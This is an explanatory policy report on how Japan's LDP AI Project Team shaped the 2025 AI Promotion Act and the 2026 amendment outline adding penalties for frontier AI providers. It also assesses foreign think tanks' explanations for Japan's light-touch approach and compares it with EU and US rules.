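# How analysts abroad read the LDP AI Project Team and Japan's AI governance model

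## What did Japan's ruling party propose on AI, and what became law?

Japan governs artificial intelligence mostly through voluntary guidelines for firms. Since 2025 it has also had a short statute, the AI Promotion Act, which sets principles and creates institutions but contains no penalties. Much of this policy started as proposals from a group of politicians in the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the main ruling party. Think tanks abroad have since treated the result as a model of light regulation. But the model they describe is changing. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would put duties and penalties on the providers of advanced AI.

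Hard law means binding rules that the state can enforce. Soft law means non-binding guidelines and standards. A basic law is a Japanese type of statute that falls somewhere between the two. Parliament passes it, but it states principles and policy directions and leaves the detailed rules to later laws or guidance.

### The AI Project Team and its first white paper

The LDP set up its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI Project Team) on 3 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Lower house member Masaaki Taira led it. Party committees of this kind have no legal power, but their members can shape bills before they reach the Diet, the national parliament. The cabinet drafts most of the bills that become law, and by long custom it submits a bill only after the ruling party's policy organs have reviewed it. The team's successor, the AI and web3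 Subcommittee, sits under the party's Policy Research Council, where that review takes place.

The team's first product was the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (AI White Paper, 2023). Since 2019 the government had kept to soft law for AI to avoid hindering innovation. In a draft dated 30 March 2023, the team argued that the grounds for this policy were weakening. AI products would increasingly cross borders and the leading models came from American and European companies, so a wide gap between Japanese and foreign rules would probably isolate Japan's AI market. The team said the government should consider measures, including legal regulation, in three areas: serious violations of human rights, national security, and improper interference in democratic processes. It did not propose a bill, and it conceded that statutes alone could not keep pace with the technology. It wanted guidelines and standards to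 fill the gaps.

Taira handed the paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023, according to a party news item that nishio reposted in translation in *AI web3 White Paper*. A year later the team wrote that the government had carried out most of its recommendations, and listed a new AI Strategy Council, public spending on computing power and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on a code of conduct for AI developers. It also took credit for Japan's AI safety institute (AISI), a public body that tests AI models, which opened in February 2024 after the team made an urgent proposal in December 2023. The timing is consistent with this account, but the paper's influence on the government is hard to establish. The account is the party's own, and it describes the 2023 paper as "the Big Bang of AI in Japan". Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023 and would have needed some AI policy anyway.

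### The 2024 draft bill

In February 2024, five members of the team's outside working group outlined a Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI, which went much further than the white paper. They set it out in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (a draft on legal governance for responsible AI; Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). Four were practising lawyers, and the fifth, Naoto Ikegai, was a professor at Hitotsubashi University.

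Their case for hard law rested on two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) in Japan, and the government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, a large American company shares information with Tokyo voluntarily, but when something goes wrong it deals first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it. Japan learns what happened later and in less detail. Both scenarios concern what the government can find out, an argument that returned in 2026.

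The scheme itself had four working parts.

Under the draft bill, the state would designate developers whose foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) exceed a certain scale and serve certain purposes. The drafters left open how to measure scale, whether developers should have to notify the state first, and whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a newsletter from a Tokyo law firm, the bill was not meant for small models or start-ups.

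**Duties.** A designated developer would have to put seven measures in place:

- internal and external safety testing in especially risky areas
- sharing of risk information with the government and other companies
- cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work
- detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties
- a way of telling users that generative AI is in use
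- publication of what the model can and cannot do
- research on the risks AI poses to society

The drafters took the list from the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had given the US government in 2023, leaving out only the eighth, a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. In an arrangement lawyers call co-regulation, the statute would state the duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, such as how often to test.

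Developers would report regularly on their compliance to the state or a third party such as AISI. The state would review the reports, publish its findings and in some cases demand corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could require further information and inspect premises.

**Sanctions.** Developers who broke the reporting duty or defied an order would face administrative surcharges or criminal penalties. The drafters set no amounts.

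None of this was party policy when the five presented it to the team on 16 February. In its second white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), dated 11 April, the team attached the outline as an annex and called on the government to build a legal framework drawing on its ideas. The English summary, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2024 New Strategies in Stage II* (2024), describes this as the "minimum necessary legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks". The team left the government to decide whom the framework should cover and what it should require. It also kept voluntary risk management as the foundation of Japanese AI governance, under the slogan of making Japan the "world's most AI-friendly country". The party thus adopted the principle of binding rules for a few very powerful models but never adopted the bill.

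### From the draft bill to the AI Promotion Act

For a few months the government seemed to be heading in the same direction. The Cabinet Office published a paper in May 2024 with separate sections on the developers of high-impact, high-risk AI and on those who provide or use it, and described guardrails as a condition of innovation. A study group under the AI Strategy Council then took over the work, meeting seven times from July 2024 and hearing from 15 researchers, companies and other parties.

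The council approved a much milder interim report on 26 December 2024. Jiji Press (2024), in *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も*, reported its central rule, that the government should regulate by law only where it cannot expect firms to act on their own. The final version, the AI Strategy Council and study group's *中間とりまとめ* (Interim Report, 2025), followed on 4 February 2025. The council's one-page overview, *中間とりまとめ 概要*, lists a stronger command centre in government, a national strategy, guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, state investigations followed by guidance and advice, and existing sector laws for areas such as essential services. The plan no longer included designated developers, the seven duties or the sanctions, but the council added that the government should keep studying the legal framework to deal with future risks.

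The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), a set of notes prepared for the government's legal bureau in January, already went through the bill article by article, with responsibilities for the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and citizens. In its public summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the Cabinet Office gave two reasons for legislating. The first was that Japan was behind in AI investment and use. It ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States, and 9% of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans. The second was public unease. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. These survey results could have supported a much stricter bill than the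 one the government wrote, and foreign analysts have offered several explanations for that choice.

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, most of the Act took effect on promulgation, on 4 June 2025, and the remaining provisions, on the AI Strategy Headquarters and the AI Basic Plan, took effect on 1 September. Writers on the Act therefore differ on which of these dates they give for its entry into force.

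Most of the law's 28 articles concern the government. The prime minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every minister, and the government must adopt a Basic Plan. In the first plan, of December 2025, the Cabinet Office set the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. That goal is close to the party's slogan from the year before. The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026.

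Two articles of the Act matter for companies. Article 7, in effect the only one addressed to them, says that businesses using AI are to cooperate with the measures of national and local government. Under Article 16, the state may collect information on AI development and use, analyse cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and on that basis give firms "guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures" (in translation). The Act sets no penalty for firms that fail to cooperate or ignore the guidance. One Asia Lawyers still warn companies not to dismiss the law, because the guidelines around it set the standard of conduct in practice. The main ones are the guidelines under Article 13, which the headquarters adopted in December 2025, and the AI Guidelines for Business.

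Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the law is working, in view of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. This clause brings agile governance, the Japanese policy of continually revising rules as a technology and its risks change, into the statute. It is also the basis for the 2026 review.

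### The party asks for penalties

In May 2026 the AI and web3 Subcommittee published the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0*. Its governance chapter is titled "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'". The chapter describes trust as coming from a combination of rules, technical controls such as model testing and auditing, and better-informed users. The recommendations are more pointed than this framing suggests. The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to examine penalties for bad-faith operators who ignore requests under Article 16, so that Japan would not be worse informed in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China. It also asked for continued study of safety reporting by operators of the AI systems most important as social infrastructure, and rejected the habit of legislating only after a serious accident.

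The subcommittee also called the 2024 draft bill "the foundation of the AI Act". This is defensible as legislative history, since the draft put a statute on the agenda, but it overstates how much of the draft's content is in the Act. Both texts promote AI and address information gathering, but the Act omits nearly all the provisions that would have bound developers.

### The 2026 amendment outline

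The government's review began on 28 October 2026, when a working group under its AI strategy panel met for the first time. 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site) lists the group's seven members in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Three of them, Ikegai and the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, helped write the 2024 draft bill, which names five authors. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office who opened the meeting, is not one of the five, so the outside experts are the most visible link to the 2024 draft.

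Members found that Article 16 worked in some cases and failed in others. One difficulty is that it presupposes an infringement that has already happened, so it is unclear whether the state can ask for reports when harm is only threatened. The group had a draft outline by 18 November. In it, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the group made the more damaging admission that some operators had refused to cooperate with the government's investigations. The drafters of 2024 had feared this kind of failure, but the group did not name the operators or identify the investigations, so it is impossible to tell whether foreign developers were responsible.

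The group considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and left most risks to existing laws and guidelines. The new rules address only AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, or that might behave unexpectedly and cause grave disruption. A service is covered if it is capable enough to play a central part in causing such harm and people in Japan use it to a certain extent. Foreign providers whose services meet both conditions are also covered. Companies that only build a covered model into their own products would probably escape the full duties. The group set no numerical threshold for capability. Members had pointed out that the computing power needed for a given capability is likely to fall, so a threshold based on computation alone would become outdated.

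A covered provider would have to take measures to keep its AI safe and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them. The group calls the penalties "indirect" because a provider would be liable for failing to report or disobeying an order, not for neglecting safety in itself. AISI would also get a larger role. The LDP subcommittee had asked for this in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal that AISI evaluate the world's frontier models before release.

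Six companies had given evidence on 11 November and asked for different things. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and risk reports every six months. Google asked the government to avoid pre-release duties and to limit incident reporting to cases such as serious actual harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that didn't reach foreign services would burden only domestic firms. The outline responds to several of these requests by addressing trade secrets, foreign providers and duplicate paperwork. It is still unsettled how Japan would enforce an order against a company with no presence in the country.

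On 27 November the panel outlined the bill. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that providers of advanced services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and that the government wanted to finalise the bill early. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Kyodo News, adds a duty to report serious incidents and lists loss of control over AI among the threats that prompted the bill. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant Strafen für Anbieter von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, also describes planned penalties for companies that do not comply with the authorities.

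The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), published on a Pakistani technology site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also mentions on-site inspections, the public naming of firms that do not comply, and a plan to submit the bill to the 2027 Diet session. Jiji's report contains no amounts, and nine days earlier the working group had not yet decided the type of penalty or its ceiling. The figures are plausible but provisional until the government publishes a bill.

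| | 2024 draft bill | 2025 AI Promotion Act | 2026 amendment outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Developers of large foundation models whom the state designates; thresholds left open | Government, research bodies, businesses and citizens in general | Providers of highly capable AI services with a certain level of use in Japan, foreign firms included; thresholds left open |
| **Duties** | Seven safety measures and regular compliance reports | Businesses cooperate with government measures (Article 7) | Safety measures, reports of serious harm, answers to official requests for information |
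| **State powers** | Designate, review, publish findings, demand corrections, inspect | Collect information, analyse cases, guide and advise (Article 16) | Demand reports, recommend, order; inspections according to Faisal |
| **Penalties** | Surcharges or criminal penalties for breaches of reporting duties or orders; no amounts | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order; up to 100 million yen and one year in prison according to Faisal |

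## How do foreign think tanks explain Japan's choice of a law without penalties?

Writers for American think tanks have variously attributed the lack of penalties to the difficulty of regulating AI, the LDP's weakness in parliament, a public with little fear of AI, companies that follow official advice anyway, and a shortage of workers. All of them wrote before the government outlined penalties in November 2026, so their explanations can be checked against later events. Companies' willingness to follow advice explains the 2025 law best, but the government came to doubt that willingness after some operators refused to cooperate with its investigations.

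### A retreat from the plans of 2024

Hiroki Habuka, a Japanese lawyer and non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gave his explanation in February 2025, in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. He read the LDP's draft bill of February 2024 and the Cabinet Office paper of that May as strong signals that Japan would regulate large foundation models. At the time the European Union and the United States seemed to be heading the same way. The interim report of February 2025 pointed in a different direction, and Habuka gave four reasons for the change:

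- AI risks are complex, and in his view AI mostly amplifies dangers that existing laws already cover.
- Methods for assessing the safety of advanced models were still limited.
- The United States had turned away from regulation, and President Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.
- The LDP lost its majority in the general election of October 2024, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass.

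The repeal cited in the American explanation came too late to influence the AI Strategy Council's cautious line, though Trump's election victory in November 2024 may have influenced the council. Jiji Press reported that the council had settled on that line by 26 December 2024, more than three weeks before Trump took office. Habuka makes the same point about DeepSeek, the cheap Chinese model that startled the industry in January 2025. It barely affected the council's report, he maintains, because the text had been drafted earlier.

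It is plausible that the government left out penalties to ease the bill through a Diet where the LDP was in the minority, but this is hard to prove. At a March 2025 event, transcribed in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), Habuka said that the opposition parties had raised no objection to the bill, but that deliberations were taking longer because of the LDP's minority position. He thought a vote might not come until the end of the year, but the Diet passed the bill in May. A bill with penalties might have met more resistance, but the government never introduced one. Some legislators evidently wanted more protection, since a lower house committee attached a call for stronger safeguards against deepfakes and explicit content, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

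At the same event Habuka changed the emphasis of his account. In February he had called the interim report a marked departure from the proposals of 2024. In March he called those proposals "the kind of exception" and said the basic policy had hardly changed since 2016. The two descriptions are compatible, but if the draft bill was a brief deviation under foreign influence, there was little reason to expect binding rules for frontier models to return soon. A working group that included three of the bill's drafters proposed such rules 20 months later.

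### Fear of criticism, and a public without fear of AI

Tagui Ichikawa, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, doubted that the 2024 draft bill was mainly about safety. In CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (June 2025), Ichikawa argued that the LDP wanted to protect Japan from criticism for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. On this reading, the bill was another attempt at interoperability, which lets firms work across countries whose AI rules differ but rest on shared principles. Japan cannot set standards through market power as the United States does, or lead global standardisation as the European Union does, so it tries to make its own rules compatible with theirs.

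Part of the record supports Ichikawa's account of the motive, including the American origin of the seven duties and the party's worry in 2023 about isolation. But the account seems too narrow, because both of the drafters' scenarios concerned a government poorly informed about a dangerous model, which is a safety problem as well as an embarrassment.

Ichikawa also offered a cultural explanation, which distinguishes ordinary social risks, such as accidents and violations of rights, from anxiety about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People who fear that AGI could threaten human survival tend to want strict rules before any harm occurs. According to Ichikawa, few Japanese share this fear, partly because of the country's religious background and the way its popular culture portrays machines. Ichikawa also thought Japanese people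 were more optimistic than Western publics about AI's effect on society, and suggested that they might view its risks much as people in China and India do. At the CSIS event, Habuka similarly traced Japan's friendliness to robots to manga and to older beliefs that spirits live in trees and stones.

Survey data contradict the claim of optimism. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published an article on the subject in March 2026, Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*. It draws on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which used a survey by the polling company Ipsos of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, about 1,000 of them in Japan. The Japanese respondents were strikingly pessimistic. Their answers resembled those in several Western countries and differed sharply from the more hopeful ones elsewhere in Asia, although they were slightly less gloomy than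 in 2022. The article also reports that:

- around 70% of the population wanted stricter regulation of AI development, in a Kyodo News poll of April 2023
- about 19% of employees used AI at work, against 30% to 55% in other countries for which the OECD had comparable data
- 36% of 18-year-olds had used generative AI, in a 2023 survey by the Nippon Foundation

The foundation's article suggests a poor economic outlook, low trust in institutions and unfamiliarity with AI as possible causes. It lists worries about jobs, privacy, unreliable output, copyright and harm to students' thinking. None of these is a fear of AGI, so Ichikawa could be right that such fear is rare in Japan. The data do not support the wider claim that the Japanese are more hopeful than Westerners or think about AI much as people in China and India do.

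In slides from November 2025, the Cabinet Office again cited public anxiety, rather than optimism, as a reason for the Act. Habuka's explanation at the CSIS event fits this better than the cultural one: Japanese companies care a great deal about safety, hesitate to adopt technology they cannot control, and prefer an agreed framework to settling disputes in court afterwards. The government therefore offers safety guidance to speed up adoption. On this view, public anxiety can lead to a law that promotes AI, because the state is trying to reassure people enough to use it.

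Some of the adoption figures are already out of date. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the communications ministry reported in July 2026 that 58.8% of individuals used generative AI in 2025, up from 26.7% in its previous white paper. The share of companies using it rose from 55.2% to 86.4%, still lower than in the United States, Germany and China.

### Companies that comply without compulsion

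Kyoko Yoshinaga (2025), of Keio University, rejected the view that Japan leaves AI companies alone. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, a November 2025 commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, she argued that Japanese companies usually follow official guidelines because ignoring them can damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter regulation later. Leading organisations also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, so they are already half committed to the result. In her view, companies fear damage to their reputation far more than legal penalties.

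Other analysts describe the same mechanism. At the CSIS event, Habuka said that people sometimes worry that Japanese companies are "too compliant", and that the interim report had therefore argued against new regulation, which might frighten them away from AI altogether. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum told the IAPP that administrative penalties are often a last resort in Japan, citing the enforcement of its privacy law. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reached a similar view in a review for *Risk Sciences*, which KeAi Publishing summarised in October 2026 in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. They stress the tradition of administrative guidance, in which ministries steer companies through legally non-binding recommendations.

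This explanation is more convincing than the cultural one because it identifies what a company stands to lose. It also implies that soft law should fail with companies that have little reason to keep a ministry happy. A developer based in California has less reason to do so than a Japanese manufacturer that wants subsidies and a seat on the next commission. Yoshinaga wrote that foreign companies too could face operational restrictions or tighter oversight if they ignored guidelines, but the AI Promotion Act gave the government no power to impose either. Ichikawa argued that guidelines also often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious actors will not follow them.

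In his CSIS report, Habuka pointed out another weakness of the law. If the government asks companies for information and then criticises what they disclose, those that answer fare worse than those that refuse. He wanted the government to limit who could see sensitive material and to use its requests to collect examples of good practice. By November 2026 some operators had refused to answer, though it is unknown whether they were foreign.

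Yoshinaga also argues that binding laws for particular sectors back up the guidelines. Algorithmic traders must register and manage their risks under the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, and a law on digital platforms requires large providers to deal fairly and openly. But her other examples mostly enable AI and do little to restrain it. Changes to copyright and privacy law made it easier to train AI models, and the amended Road Traffic Act permits highly automated driving under certain conditions.

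Sector laws also leave a gap in the regulation of frontier models. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that at the working group's first meeting, in October 2026, a member pointed out that such laws apply close to the point of use, so nothing governs how a company develops and tests a model. Medical law covers a hospital's use of a diagnostic system, for instance, but no sector regulator is responsible for a general model that could help someone plan a cyberattack.

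Yoshinaga wrote that soft law depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government might need stronger measures if these failed. She also suggested reviving an older Japanese principle that developers should pay attention to whether people can control their systems.

### A shortage of workers

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, has examined Japan's AI policy in relation to the labour market. In *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) compare how South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore plan to use AI as their workforces shrink. They describe the five governments as all needing to allocate scarce workers, whereas the American debate is mostly about workers losing their jobs. They find that in Japan companies lead and the state offers incentives, with a "lighter touch" than the industrial policy of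 South Korea and China. They trace this approach from Society 5.0, a government vision of 2015 and 2016 for joining digital systems to the physical economy, to the AI Basic Plan of 2025 and its support for retraining.

The article addresses the AI law indirectly. It does not discuss the LDP's white papers, and its "lighter touch" refers to industrial policy, not to penalties. Labour scarcity is a good reason to promote AI, but it cannot by itself explain why Japan chose such a light approach, since, according to the article, South Korea and China face the same pressure and intervene more heavily.

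Wang and Yokoyama connect the shortage to the law more directly. Yokoyama argues that Japan's problem is urgent because of what the country loses by leaving AI unused, not because of the risks of using it. Farming, nursing, construction, retail and logistics are short of workers, and the engineers who maintain ageing industrial computer systems are close to retirement. If the problem is that AI goes unused, a law that organises its promotion is a sensible answer. Wang and Yokoyama also found that Japanese respondents scored among the highest in objective tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding.

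The strategy has partly achieved its own aims. Personal use rose sharply after the Act, and companies tried out AI at close to international rates, but small and medium-sized firms did not catch up with large ones in putting it to work. Wang argues that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not supply the capital, technical staff or managerial authority that a company needs to rebuild its processes. On safety, the authors warned that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare events with very large consequences, and that a law built around promotion may make later regulation harder. They proposed using the annual revision of the Basic Plan to address this, since it can change policy without reopening the law. The working group met to begin reopening the law nine days after the publisher's summary appeared.

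### Which explanations survive the turn to penalties?

The first public sign of the turn came from the LDP, and news outlets interpreted it differently. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026), a summary of AI White Paper 2.0, emphasizes possible fines and a mixture of soft and hard law. The Miami Herald linked the party's proposal to copyright and reported that the LDP wanted a more active approach to operators that repeatedly generate infringing content. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek covered concerns about both copyright and deepfakes in *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*. Readers of the last two articles would have expected any penalties to protect artists and the victims of fake images.

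The government's November outline had a different purpose from the party's paper. Its new duties concern catastrophic misuse and malfunction, and the working group left problems in individual fields to existing rules, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. It did keep the paper's complaint that the government could not make companies answer its questions.

American deregulation is a poor explanation. US federal policy was still voluntary in 2026, so if Japan were simply following Washington, it would have left its law unchanged. The working group cited the laws of California and the European Union, which impose duties on AI developers. This is consistent with a weaker claim, closer to Ichikawa's idea of interoperability, that Japan finds binding rules easier to adopt once other large jurisdictions have them.

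The LDP's position in parliament changed before the penalties arrived, when the ruling coalition won the February 2026 general election. *Post Election Japan*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the victory greatly strengthened Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's administration. This fits Habuka's account, since a weak government passed the mild law and a stronger one moved to toughen it. But Hogan Lovells expected the election to speed up existing policy more than change its direction, and told overseas companies that their main risk in Japan was losing trust, not paying fines. Although the victory may have made penalties easier to pass, it does not explain why the government wanted them.

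Two developments help explain the amendment. The first was growing concern about harm from AI. Jiji Press cited an increase in cyberattacks using AI as background to the amendment, and the working group wrote that concern about serious harm from AI had grown since the start of 2026. The second was that the state had tried gathering information on a voluntary basis and found that this only partly worked. One member of the group thought it might be time to require some disclosures by law.

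Habuka's argument that AI amplifies familiar risks still holds for most uses of the technology, since the group considered a single law for all AI risks inappropriate. It made an exception for unknown risks and for harm on a scale that existing law cannot handle. The weak testing methods he pointed to are still a problem, since the group has yet to say how it will measure whether a model is capable enough to fall under the duties. The government is now legislating while it builds up its ability to test. Hogan Lovells reported that Takaichi planned to expand Japan's AISI towards the size of the British institute, about 200 staff.

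Wang and Yokoyama's warning that a promotional law would hinder regulation was too pessimistic about timing, but the outline shows some of the effect they feared, since the group saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI. Two days after the outline, News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported that another government council had begun working to remove rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027.

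The explanation that has held up best is that Japan postponed penalties. When the Act passed, Seth Hays of the consultancy APAC GATES told the IAPP that the law had no enforcement mechanism yet but left the government room to develop one, and that this was intentional. Early in 2025, in a Diet debate about DeepSeek that Habuka recounts, then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba had promised legislation under which the state would first give guidance and then take stronger measures if guidance was not enough. The 2025 Act provided for guidance, and the amendment would add the stronger measures.

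### Who writes the analysis?

Much of this analysis is Japanese, though foreign institutions published it. Habuka, Ichikawa, Yoshinaga and Yokoyama all work at Japanese universities. Habuka was previously an official at the economy ministry, where he wrote several of the white papers on agile governance that became a foundation of the country's AI policy. By March 2025 he was representative director of the AI Governance Association, a body of nearly 100 companies, most of them Japanese. The Japanese government supported Ichikawa's report, and a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a state research funder, supported Yoshinaga's research.

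These authors know things that an outsider would struggle to find out. They read the committee papers in Japanese, and Habuka can describe from experience how the ministries divide their work. They also criticise the government. Ichikawa wrote that only two ministries had any real expertise in AI and that the Cabinet Office relied on staff borrowed from them for short periods. Habuka objected that the study group behind the interim report held closed discussions.

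These writers are probably biased towards justifying the existing policy. Someone who helped to design agile governance has reason to see the 2024 draft bill as an exception, and the head of an industry association has reason to prefer guidance to sanctions. Their shared view that Japanese companies comply voluntarily is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from independent observers, especially as they give few figures on how often companies follow the guidelines. The working group's finding that some operators refused to cooperate is a small piece of evidence against that view, but it comes from the body that had tried to rely on compliance.

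Excluding the Japanese authors' work would not solve the problem, because the Carnegie article, written by members of Carnegie's own Asia programme, contains much less about the law.

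## Where does Japan stand between the European Union and the United States?

Japan stood at the permissive end of the range under its 2025 law, which put no enforceable duties on companies. It relied on existing laws much as the US federal government does. Commentators often place Japan between a strict European Union and a permissive United States, which is misleading for the 2025 law. The 2026 amendment outline would bring Japan closer to the EU and California, but only for the most capable AI services.

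Habuka compared Japan, the European Union and the United States in detail in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, published in 2025 after the AI Promotion Act had come fully into force. He found that all three governments treat AI as a national priority, want their own officials to use it, fund research into testing it and work closely with industry. Some of this similarity comes from the documents he chose, the American AI Action Plan and the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, which are largely about investment and competitiveness, and the differences are clearer in the laws.

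### General laws, sector laws and penalties

Japan and the United States both regulate AI mainly through rules for particular fields, such as medicine, finance and driving. The EU AI Act covers the whole economy. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Japan's AI Promotion Act is also general in scope, which is why *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American privacy think tank, compares it with the EU's law. But the Japanese Act mostly organises the work of government, and sector law still governs what companies may do.

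Much of Japan's recent work on sector law has made AI easier to use. Habuka reports that by May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 laws, regulations and circulars it had marked as "analog", such as those requiring a person to inspect something by eye. A year later, the Diet was debating changes to the privacy law, according to the full Japanese text of the LDP's AI White Paper 2.0 (*AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, 2026). The plan Habuka describes would let companies share personal data without consent if they used it only for statistics, a category that includes AI development.

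The EU and Japan also differ on when the authorities can act. A European provider of a high-risk system must have a risk management system, technical documentation and quality controls, and a regulator can act if these are missing, even if nobody has been harmed. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business recommend largely the same steps, but a company that skips them has broken no law, and the authorities can act only if a harmful result violates an existing statute.

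This gives companies more freedom, but it works only if they know who will be held responsible for harm. Habuka concedes that the inspection reforms allow AI to replace a human inspector without settling which systems are good enough or who is liable when one fails. A cautious company may find that uncertainty harder to handle than a European list of requirements.

Japan's AI rules carried no fines in 2025, while the EU's maximum fines ranged from €7.5 million to €35 million, or 1% to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, depending on the breach, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Forum thought that public naming might still deter Japanese companies, and cited press reports that the government would probably have this power. Faisal later listed naming among the powers in the planned amendment, which suggests that the 2025 Act gave it no firm basis. Faisal also calls Japan the most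 permissive major economy on AI regulation, but that is debatable because the United States has no general federal AI statute.

### What AI says, and whose values it carries

On political content in AI output, Japan differs from the United States rather than taking a middle position. The American plan of July 2025 called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change from a federal risk management framework. It also called for the government to buy AI that pursues "objective truth". Habuka describes this as intervention in the output of AI systems. Japanese policy papers name values such as human rights, democracy and fairness, but he found nothing in them about excluding particular political or social views from AI.

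The American intervention is narrower than his wording suggests. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the July 2025 order as stopping the federal government from using ideologically biased models. The order therefore applies to what the government buys, though it can still affect everyone else if developers sell the same models to the government and the public.

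Habuka connects this to the two countries' aims abroad. The United States wants technological dominance and plans to promote its standards to allies along with its chips and models. In his summary, it "aims for the export of its own values," whereas Japan wants interoperability between countries that keep their own values.

The LDP's 2026 white paper partly supports Habuka. The LDP wanted people to be able to compare several models and evaluation standards, so that they had a choice about what an AI system maximises and which values it puts first. But Habuka's main example of interoperability is the Hiroshima AI Process, which came from the G7, a group of rich democracies that already had similar values. Its success is weak evidence that interoperability can work between countries that really disagree. Interoperability also suits Japan because, as Ichikawa noted, Japan cannot set the rules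 itself.

### An AI tool that scores job applicants

Suppose a company buys software that reads applications and ranks the candidates.

In the EU this is a high-risk use. The provider must manage risks, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it, and the employer must assign someone to do so. Habuka lists emotion inference as a high-risk use, but the Act bans it in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. Software that scored a candidate's mood in a video interview would therefore be illegal. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027.

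Japan has no special rules for AI hiring tools. Existing labour and privacy laws apply, and employers may follow the AI Guidelines for Business. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment has to show that the treatment broke a general law.

In the United States, the rules on using AI in hiring depend on where the job is. Federal law against employment discrimination applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. New York City also requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged that law in court, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the federal Justice Department intervened in the case. An American employer can therefore face stricter rules than a Japanese one, even though US federal policy is as light as Japan's.

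Habuka sees a cultural difference behind the European and Japanese rules. He argues that Europeans regard AI strictly as a human tool and so find it risky for AI to evaluate people, while Japan is more accepting of "a horizontal relationship between humans and AI". His evidence is that the EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems and Japan does not.

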